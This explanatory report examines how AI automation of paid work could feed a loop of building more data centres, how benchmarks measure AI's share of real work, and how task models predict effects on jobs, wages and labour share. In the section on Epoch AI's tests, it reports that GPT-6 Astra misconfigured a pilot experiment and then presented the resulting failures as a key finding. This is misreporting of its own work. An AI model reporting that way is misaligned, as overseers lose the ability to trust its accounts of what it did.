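# Automation of jobs by AI and the feedback loop of building data centres to run more AI workers

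## What is the feedback loop between AI workers and data centres?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work that people do for pay, such as writing software, answering customers' questions and reviewing contracts. They run on specialised chips in data centres. A feedback loop arises when the money that AI systems earn pays for more chips and data centres, which can run more AI systems to earn more money. The strength of this loop matters a good deal for wages and economic growth. A strong loop would let the supply of labour grow as fast as factories can make chips, while a weak one would mean that AI spreads through the economy and then levels off, as most useful technologies have.

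A job is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, drafts contract clauses, phones clients and appears in court. Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when a ticket machine replaces a clerk in selling train tickets. Augmentation means that a machine helps a person do the task, as when a spelling checker flags a word and the writer decides whether to change it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made much the same distinction in its first index of AI use, which Axios covered in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The same task can be automated or augmented. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median blog-writing session in Claude Code, a tool that works with less supervision, contained a single human prompt.

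One AI worker is the amount of running AI needed to supply the working hours of one full-time person, on tasks the AI can do. The research group Epoch AI counts "digital workers" this way but warns that a million of them could not simply take over a million people's jobs, because most jobs include tasks that AI cannot yet do.

With those terms, the loop has five links:

1. AI does paid work.
2. The work earns revenue.
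3. Revenue and borrowed money buy chips and data centres.
4. The new chips and data centres run more AI workers.
5. More AI workers take on more work, and the loop starts again.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes its own business in nearly these terms. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". Compute means the amount of calculation that chips can perform, and also the chips themselves. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power draw in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. Friar concludes that compute limits how much the company can sell. That may be right, but compute and revenue would also rise together if revenue were buying the compute, or if investors' enthusiasm were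 driving both. Three annual figures from a company that relies on outside capital cannot show which explanation is correct.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the company-level version of the loop as "self-evidently already occurring", meaning that an AI company with growing revenue can afford more chips. This is a much weaker claim than saying that revenue pays for all the chips.

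### What each link needs

Customers pay for AI work only if the finished result is cheaper or better than the alternatives, and running the model may be a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI gives the example of a bug that takes a software engineer an hour to fix, at $50 to $100, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 model could fix for $1 to $10. These figures leave out the cost of failed attempts and of having a person check the fix. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. Suppose each attempt costs $5, half of the attempts succeed, and an engineer on $80 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each one. A working fix then costs $50 on average, compared with $5 if every attempt succeeded and none needed checking, and $80 if the engineer spent an hour fixing the bug instead.

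AI work earns money to reinvest only if its price exceeds the cost of inference, which means running a model after it has been trained, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. The gap is wide at Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that it took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by usage, and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Competition can close such a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, so revenue from that model will hold steady only if customers buy five times as much. If they buy less, customers still benefit from cheaper AI, but the company has less to spend on chips.

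Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived equipment and buildings. For AI, this mainly means chips and data centres, and the company that sells the AI work often does not buy them itself. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its revenue reaches the chip makers through those companies. The buyer must expect the chips to earn back their cost, and must pay for them before they have earned anything. Borrowing and share sales cover that gap. They also make the loop hard to observe from outside, because a data centre paid for with last year's AI earnings looks the same as one paid for with a loan made in the hope of next year's.

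The timing also adds a risk. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments to future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more. The company must pay much of this even if its customers use little of its AI, while many of those customers can cut back with little or no notice.

A finished data centre adds AI workers only if it has electricity and its operator assigns chips to inference rather than to training and experiments. In one half-year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so about 80% of the combined spending went towards future models. Some of that spending should produce better AI workers later, but it does not increase the number available now.

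The feedback loop also requires enough work for the AI workers to do. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd gives electric lighting as an example of a technology that changed daily life without such a loop, because people don't keep buying more lights once their house has them. The AI loop would also stop if one more chip brought in less revenue than it cost. Todd imagines a world where everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking each tiny decision, and nobody would pay for another. Lower prices delay that point by making more work worth doing, and better models delay it by doing tasks that earlier ones could not do at any price.

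Cunningham and colleagues define the strength of a feedback loop as the product of the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input, with other inputs fixed. To take invented numbers, suppose 1% more compute makes AI 0.5% more capable, 1% more capability raises revenue by 1.5%, and 1% more revenue raises purchases of compute by 1%. The product is 0.75, so compute still grows, but its growth rate falls as the stock gets larger, unless money arrives from outside. If the product were above 1, the growth rate would rise. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one close to zero is enough to stop the loop, however strong the other links are. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the product for the loop that runs through revenue. They calibrate a simpler model without that loop, partly because they expect the wider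 economic loops to be slower.

### Why output makes more machines but not more people

Part of this loop already exists in ordinary growth, since businesses have always spent profits on machines, but people have to run those machines. Todd points out that an economy that doubles its output can reinvest the gain in tools and factories but not in workers, and the same workforce in a factory twice the size does not produce twice as much.

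Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that over the last 10,000 years labour could accumulate much as capital and technology could, because more food supported more people, who produced more food. The demographic transition, in which families have fewer children as countries grow richer, broke that connection. In rich countries today, higher output leads to more chips but not a larger population. Epoch AI notes that the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a more recent column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes the result as an economy in which "AI labour" accumulates through investment.

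The power loom shows what happens without that possibility. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) finds that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, by tending seven or eight power looms instead of a single handloom. But the looms still needed a weaver to deal with empty bobbins, broken yarn, and shuttles that jammed or flew out. In the simplest version of Bessen's model, where looms stop at predictable times, adding looms beyond the number that keeps one weaver fully busy does not raise output, because the extra looms stand idle. A mill owner who put profits into more looms had to hire more weavers as well.

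Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. It is different from the elasticities that measure the links of the loop. If the rent of a self-checkout till falls by 10% relative to a cashier's wage and supermarkets respond by using about 20% more tills per cashier, the elasticity is roughly 2. If they use only 3% more, it is about 0.3. Inputs are called gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. In Bessen's simplest case, the elasticity between looms and weavers is zero.

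The number matters for the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, with the rest going to owners of capital. A bakery that has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and pays its bakers $60, has a labour share of 60%. When machines get cheaper, the labour share falls if machines and workers are gross substitutes and rises if they are gross complements. A rising labour share does not protect any particular worker, and a machine that needs a worker can still ruin a trade. In early nineteenth-century Britain, the power loom raised the cotton industry's profits and output while weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades, according to the Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026).

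Adding an AI worker may require no extra people, because its operator can copy existing software onto new chips without having to find, train or pay a recruit. Today's systems come closer to this on some tasks than on others, and the people who write the prompts and check the results are needed in the way weavers were needed to tend looms. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that users took about one and a half times as many turns in work conversations that matched the best-paid third of occupations as in those that matched the worst-paid third, so people seem to stay more involved in the best-paid work. If one person can supervise only ten AI workers, an eleventh would sit idle until the employer found another supervisor, and the loop could run only as fast as employers find supervisors. The number each person can supervise may rise, however, even if the models don't improve. Bessen attributes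 much of the labour saving in weaving to skills that weavers learned on the job, and people who manage AI systems may likewise learn to handle more of them.

### The research loop

Discussions of AI and growth often conflate two loops. In the investment loop, described so far, AI earns money that buys compute. The other is the research loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) splits the research loop into two parts: AI systems add to the workforce that does AI research, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which add to it again.

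The research loop can increase the number of AI workers without new data centres. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, because the same chips can then supply more research labour. Todd estimates that, each year for five years, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. People did most of the research behind those algorithms, and it is not yet known how much faster this research will go as AI does more of it.

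Either loop can run without the other. A company could sell the same customer-service model for years and spend the revenue on more chips, with no AI doing any research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms but not at most other paid work, so AI research speeds up while the wider economy changes little. Todd describes two camps of forecasters. One expects millions of AI researchers to transform the technology inside data centres while daily life looks the same. The other doubts the research loop and expects chips, robots and reinvested earnings to drive the change over a longer period. Todd guesses that a research-driven surge would take a few months and the other loops five to twenty years.

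On current evidence, the research loop does not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since AI coding agents arrived, but they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

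When both loops run, each helps the other. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, working with the company's engineers, helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, which lets the same budget do 25% more work. Revenue, in turn, pays for the chips on which human and AI researchers run their experiments, and a shortage of those chips could slow the research loop however capable the researchers are. Anthropic is trying to run both loops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines the two loops in its growth model. Their separate effects are hard to measure, because prices alone don't reveal whether AI work became cheaper through newer chips, human researchers or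 AI researchers.

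## How much paid work can AI do today?

The feedback loop starts with AI doing work that somebody will pay for. Four tests try to measure how much of this work current models can do, with very different results. On one, the best model completes about one project in six, while on another several models score above 80%. Much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks and how good the result has to be to count.

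| Test | Tasks | Judges | Latest result | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's own work | 11 tasks from one research group (October 2026 round) | Epoch AI, by the standard it sets for employees | None of six models met the standard (November 2026) | All other employers |
| GDPval, from OpenAI | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | People comparing AI work with a professional's | 79–86% on public tasks and 58–65% on held-out ones, for five recent models | Most manual work, and back-and-forth with colleagues |
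| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | People comparing AI work with a paid freelancer's | 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 | Finding clients and agreeing what they want |
| Time horizons, from the evaluation group METR | About 230 tasks, mostly in software | Mostly automatic scoring | About 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Most work outside software, and any task over 30 hours |

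### Finished work that people judge

Epoch AI's test has the fewest tasks and probably the strictest standard. In the October round, six models tried graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

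In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had handed it in. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November, and again none met the employee standard.

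AI already does some of Epoch's work that the test leaves out. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the testers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the test will contain only tasks that AI fails, however much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

GDPval covers far more occupations. OpenAI chose them from the industries that contribute most to US output, and human judges decide whether the AI's work matches or beats a skilled worker's, according to *OpenAI's Latest Model Is Scarily Good at These Important Work Functions* (2025). At launch, OpenAI said the best models were already approaching the quality of industry experts' work. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* notes that OpenAI also acknowledged the test covers very few of the tasks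 people do in their jobs.

The more recent scores need some care, because part of the test is public and AI companies can train their models on similar tasks. Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard* compares results on the public tasks with results on new tasks for the same 44 occupations:

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
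| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models do worse on the new tasks. This may be because the new tasks are harder, but that alone wouldn't obviously move Fable 5 from last place to first. I think the held-out column is the best one to rely on, since its scores are less likely to reflect familiarity with the test.

 

A newer model can also do worse on this kind of work while improving elsewhere. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. But on a test of business workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%.

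Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose which fields to test by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track the best models but a poor way to estimate how much of all paid work AI can do, because they deliberately left out large employers such as government.

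The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients paid for, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. An AI passes a project only if human evaluators find its work at least as good as the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

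This is a sixfold rise from a very low base. Better models may not explain all of it, because the testers also improved the set-up over that time. For example, they added a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work until it approves the work or the money runs out.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can do. It times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's time horizon, the curve has this form:

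chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

A model has a 50% chance of success on a task of length *h*, and *b* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With *b* equal to 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks, but it reaches 80% only on tasks of two and a half hours or less. The 80% figure is more useful to an employer who needs reliable work.

Both figures are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The tests also include few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's February estimate of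 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. Stronger models have come out since, and these tasks are too short to measure how much longer their horizons are.

Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and clicking on a screen than for software tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. Models have since become better at using computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

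Time horizons don't work on the Remote Labor Index, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do an illustrator's or a sound engineer's work.

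### From tasks to jobs

A model that can do most of a job's tasks may still be too unreliable to replace the worker. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, where the work changes during the day and the model must follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. If success on one day did not affect the next, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only about 16% of the time.

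An experienced employee also knows things that aren't in any brief. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose fixing a program takes a new contractor two hours but takes the engineer who wrote it 20 minutes. An AI that can fix it saves that engineer at most 20 minutes, minus the time spent explaining the problem and checking the result.

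Checking AI work takes a lot of effort when mistakes are hard to see. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open the 3D model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to check the work, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but a business that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

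Failed attempts also add to the cost. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of $600 for the human version. The actual computing cost was lower because many attempts stayed under the limit, but the $950 figure leaves out the wages of the people who judged which projects were acceptable.

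In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick adds that these tasks are only one part of most jobs and exclude dealing with other people and the physical world. METR estimates that an older model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

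Some jobs also exist partly because somebody has to answer for the result. An auditor who signs off false accounts can lose their licence or be taken to court, and clients are partly paying for that accountability. An AI might check the accounts better than the auditor, but the client would still need a person or company to accept liability. Better models don't remove this obstacle, though insurers and lawmakers could.

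These obstacles affect how suddenly automation arrives. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reports research in which AI improved gradually across many workplace tasks, and concludes that companies and workers have time to prepare. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task once the AI's work is good enough to accept. Both can be right, because a model's steady improvement from meeting 65% of a task's requirements to meeting 95% may change little about who does the task, and the last few points may then change it quickly.

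### What people already hand to AI

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten work tasks. Twenty percent said that AI now handles at least one task they previously gave to a coworker or contractor. Among the people who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25%, for maintaining records, to 57%.

Ipsos (2026) drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel, which makes the survey more trustworthy than one of volunteers. The 20% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how much of their work AI does. Someone who used to ask a colleague for one translation a month counts the same as someone who stopped hiring a designer. The survey also cannot show whether the colleague or the designer found other work.

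Most AI use at work appears to be for fairly ordinary office tasks. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), the most common use was searching for information or technical help, at 37%, followed by writing and generating ideas, at 32% each. Fewer people used AI for coding, customer support or logistics. About a third of those who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. These are workers' own estimates, which may leave out time spent correcting the AI's mistakes.

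Anthropic's Economic Index uses records of conversations with Claude instead of people's memories. Its first edition, in February 2025, classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more, and the September 2025 edition classed 77% of their use as automation. The classification covers only the conversation, so a request that looks like full delegation may come from someone who then spends an hour rewriting the answer.

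Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) finds that employment trends across occupations correlate with automation but not with augmentation.

Anthropic is an extreme case of delegating work to AI. It reported in its October 2026 share prospectus that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, although more code is not necessarily better code. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The gap between 90% and 26% illustrates the difference between a task and a job, since engineers who no longer write much code still decide what to build and review the result. The 26% estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has an interest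 in showing that its product works.

### Exposure scores

Economists often want a figure for every occupation, including those that no benchmark covers. They use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built one of the best-known sets. They started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and had people and the GPT-4 model label each task in one of three ways:

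- The task is directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality.
- It is indirectly exposed if this would require additional software built around the model.
- It is not exposed if neither would halve the time.

The main score counts a directly exposed task as 1 and an indirectly exposed task as one half. If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, with six directly exposed and eight indirectly exposed, it would score (6 + 4) / 20, or 50%. The score would be 30% without any extra software and 70% with all of it. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

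A task counts as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, even if a person still does it, so the score mixes automation with augmentation. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the jobs will disappear, or even that AI can do half of the work. The score also leaves out the price of the AI, the cost of checking its work, the law, and whether customers would buy more if the work became cheaper. The labels are guesses made in 2023 about what a model could do, and some will be wrong for current models.

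*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne had experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations. They said that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

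Exposure scores are more useful for comparing occupations. If employment falls in highly exposed occupations but stays steady in similar ones with low exposure, AI is a more plausible cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses exposure this way to choose which workers' employment to watch most closely.

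## When does automating tasks reduce jobs and pay?

An occupation can lose many of its tasks to AI and still employ more people than before. The number of jobs depends mainly on how much cheaper the work gets and how much more of it customers then buy. Pay depends on how easily AI can replace the remaining workers. Economists often study both effects with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed since the 2010s.

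### The task model

In the task model, making a product requires a set of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the research, describes two effects on workers when machines become the cheaper option for tasks that people used to do. The displacement effect is that people lose those tasks to machines. The productivity effect is that costs fall, so firms can lower their prices, sell more, and hire more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Customers can also spend the savings on other products, which creates work elsewhere.

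People can also gain new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their model, new tasks always raise the labour share and the demand for labour, because people have an advantage over machines in them. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry-level data, since nobody keeps a record of which tasks people and machines have done over the years.

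In the model, the productivity effect need not be the larger one. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) finds that if the amount of capital stays fixed, automation lowers employment and the labour share, and may lower wages too. Capital grows quickly during a data-centre boom, so this result is more useful for the first months after a new AI model comes out than for the following decade.

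### A product with ten tasks

Suppose a product needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, and people do each task for 10, so one unit costs 100. AI then takes over four of the tasks at a cost of 1 each. The six human tasks still cost 60 and the four AI tasks cost 4, so a unit now costs 64. Each unit also needs 40% less human work.

If the price follows the cost down, customers buy more. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how much more: a 1% price cut raises sales by about *e*%. Sales then grow by a factor of (100/64)^*e*, and each unit needs 0.6 times as much human work as before, so:

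new employment / old employment = 0.6 × (100/64)^*e*

| Price elasticity *e* | Change in sales | Change in employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +25% | −25% |
| 1 | +56% | −6% |
| 1.14 | +67% | about 0 |
| 2 | +144% | +46% |

A household needs only one tax return a year, however cheap it gets, so tax preparation probably belongs near the top of this table. Custom software may belong near the bottom, because many small businesses want it but can't afford it at current prices.

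The cost saving matters as well as the elasticity. If AI did the same four tasks for 9 each instead of 1, a unit would cost 96. Workers would lose the same share of the work on each unit, but employment would fall unless *e* were at least about 12.5, which is implausibly high for a whole industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, where machines displace people but barely raise productivity. For a given set of automated tasks, workers in the trade are therefore better off if AI is much cheaper than they are, rather than only slightly cheaper.

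New tasks for people reduce the job losses. Suppose the maker adds an eleventh task, such as fitting the product to each customer's needs, which a person does for 10. If customers value this at exactly 10, they will buy as many units at 74 as they would of the plainer version at 64. Human work per unit is now 70% of its old level, so at *e* = 0.5 employment falls by 12.5% instead of 25%.

The example assumes that competition forces the seller to pass on the whole saving. If the seller keeps half of it and charges 82, employment falls by 11% even at *e* = 2. If the price stays at 100, employment falls by 40% whatever the elasticity.

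It also assumes that customers have as much to spend as before. This is reasonable for one product but not for an economy in which many firms automate at once, because the workers they lay off are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms will automate too much because each firm gets the full saving from its own layoffs, while much of the lost spending hurts other firms. The paper also argues, informally and without modelling it, that the problem would be smaller but still present when tasks are complements, as in the ten-task example. But lower prices leave customers with more money, so the net effect depends on who receives the savings and how much of them they spend.

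### How wages can rise while the labour share falls

In the ten-task example, wages make up all of the product's cost at first and 60/64 of it (about 94%) after AI takes over four tasks. This labour share falls by the same amount whether employment drops by a quarter or rises by almost half. The example holds hourly pay fixed, so it can't show how automation affects pay.

The average hourly wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If an hour of work produces $100 of output and the labour share is 60%, the wage is $60. If automation raises output to $115 an hour and lowers the labour share to 55%, the wage rises to $63.25. With that fall in the labour share, the wage rises as long as output per hour grows by more than about 9%.

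Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out when this happens in a model of a whole economy. Output depends on physical capital *K* (buildings and ordinary machines), hours of human work *H*, and AI capital *A* with productivity *φ*:

output = *K*^*α* × [*H*^*ρ* + (*φA*)^*ρ*]^((1 − *α*)/*ρ*)

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to physical capital, which Yango sets at 0.33. The number *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. Yango sets *σ* at 2, which makes them gross substitutes and gives *ρ* = 0.5. AI accounts for 20.6% of the combined contribution of people and AI, and Yango holds physical capital and hours of work fixed. Writing *s* for that 20.6%, the effects of adding AI capital are:

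| | Effect of 1% more AI capital | Effect of 10% more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | (1 − *α*)*s* | +1.38% |
| Wage | (1 − *α* − *ρ*)*s* | +0.35% |
| Labour share | −*ρs* | −1.03% |

The wage change is the productivity effect minus the displacement effect, or 1.38 − 1.03. More AI lowers the labour share whenever *σ* is above 1, but it lowers wages only when *σ* is above 1/*α*, or about 3. Between those values, it raises wages while lowering the labour share. If *σ* were 4 and AI's share stayed the same, 10% more AI capital would lower wages by about 0.16%, although output would rise as much as before.

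Yango chose the value of 2 rather than estimating it. The paper calls it conservative because published estimates for capital and labour in general run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates mostly describe machines that people operate, and an AI worker that does a person's tasks without help may be a much closer substitute.

The wage gain also depends on the elasticity between physical capital and the combination of people and AI, which the basic model sets at 1. Yango shows that if this elasticity is below about 0.67, more AI lowers wages even when *σ* is 2, because people and AI compete for a limited supply of buildings and machines. Two of the three estimates Yango cites for capital and labour lie mostly or entirely below 0.67. The model's prediction of a falling labour share is therefore safer than its prediction of a rising wage.

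Autor and Kausik (2026) are more optimistic about wages in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Workers would earn nothing if the labour share were zero, and output would be low if it were 100%, because machines would contribute nothing, so the wage is usually highest at some share in between. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, this best share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above this level, more automation raises the average wage while lowering the labour share.

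Autor and Kausik estimate that in all twelve rich countries they study, the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages. For the United States, they calculate that a 1% fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

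These estimates are fragile because the formula behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars for the United States. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars would lower the logarithm by 6.9 and, if the other fitted numbers stayed the same, change the sign of the US result, even though nothing in the economy had changed. The 16% figure therefore deserves little weight, but the general argument that wages can rise while the labour share falls does not depend on it.

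The assumption of competition matters too. If market power rather than better technology reduces the labour share, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall as well, because workers then get a smaller share of output that has not grown.

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because of a union or because the employer pays extra to keep them. Economists call the difference a rent, and a fully competitive model leaves it out. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) show in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that automation targets tasks with high rents, which makes wage losses larger. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour, could earn $25 elsewhere, and faces an AI system that does the work for $30. If the employer automates, it saves $10 an hour and the worker loses $15. The economy as a whole loses $5 an hour, because it spends $30 on AI to free up a worker who produces only $25 in another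 job.

### Does AI replace skilled workers or complement them?

Whether automating tasks reduces jobs and pay depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, which few researchers have tried to estimate for a whole economy. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, fits a model of US production to data from 1963 to 2024. The model has five inputs: buildings, equipment, AI capital, workers with a college degree and workers without one. It first combines the graduates with equipment, then combines that bundle with AI capital.

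The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI capital and the bundle of graduates and equipment is about 0.89. Because this is below 1, AI and the bundle are gross complements, so cheaper AI raises demand for graduates and equipment together. AI's weight in production is small, at about 2.4% of the income that goes to graduates, equipment and AI.

This is evidence that AI capital had not replaced skilled workers on a large scale by 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI workers of 2026. The accelerator chips that run AI have too short a history for this kind of estimate, so Luduvice and Pinheiro use investment in computers and peripherals as a stand-in. That category includes AI servers but also ordinary office computers, which need a person to use them. The AI-specific parts of the estimate use data only from 2013 onwards.

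The statistical uncertainty is also larger than it first appears. Luduvice and Pinheiro re-estimated the model on 500 reshuffled versions of their data, and the elasticity came out below 1 every time, mostly between 0.76 and 0.95. But each search started from a point where AI and the bundle were complements, and did not directly explore the values at which they would be substitutes. A separate check covered those values, and they fit the data worse.

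The version of the model that Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate has no direct link between AI and workers without a degree, so it can't show whether AI replaces, for example, a call-centre worker who didn't go to college.

Luduvice and Pinheiro also use the model to compare cheaper AI with wider use of AI:

| Change | Output | AI capital | Graduate wage relative to others (1.82 at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
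| AI costs half as much | +1.0% | +89% | 1.85 |
| AI's weight in production doubles | −1.9% | +81% | 1.73 |
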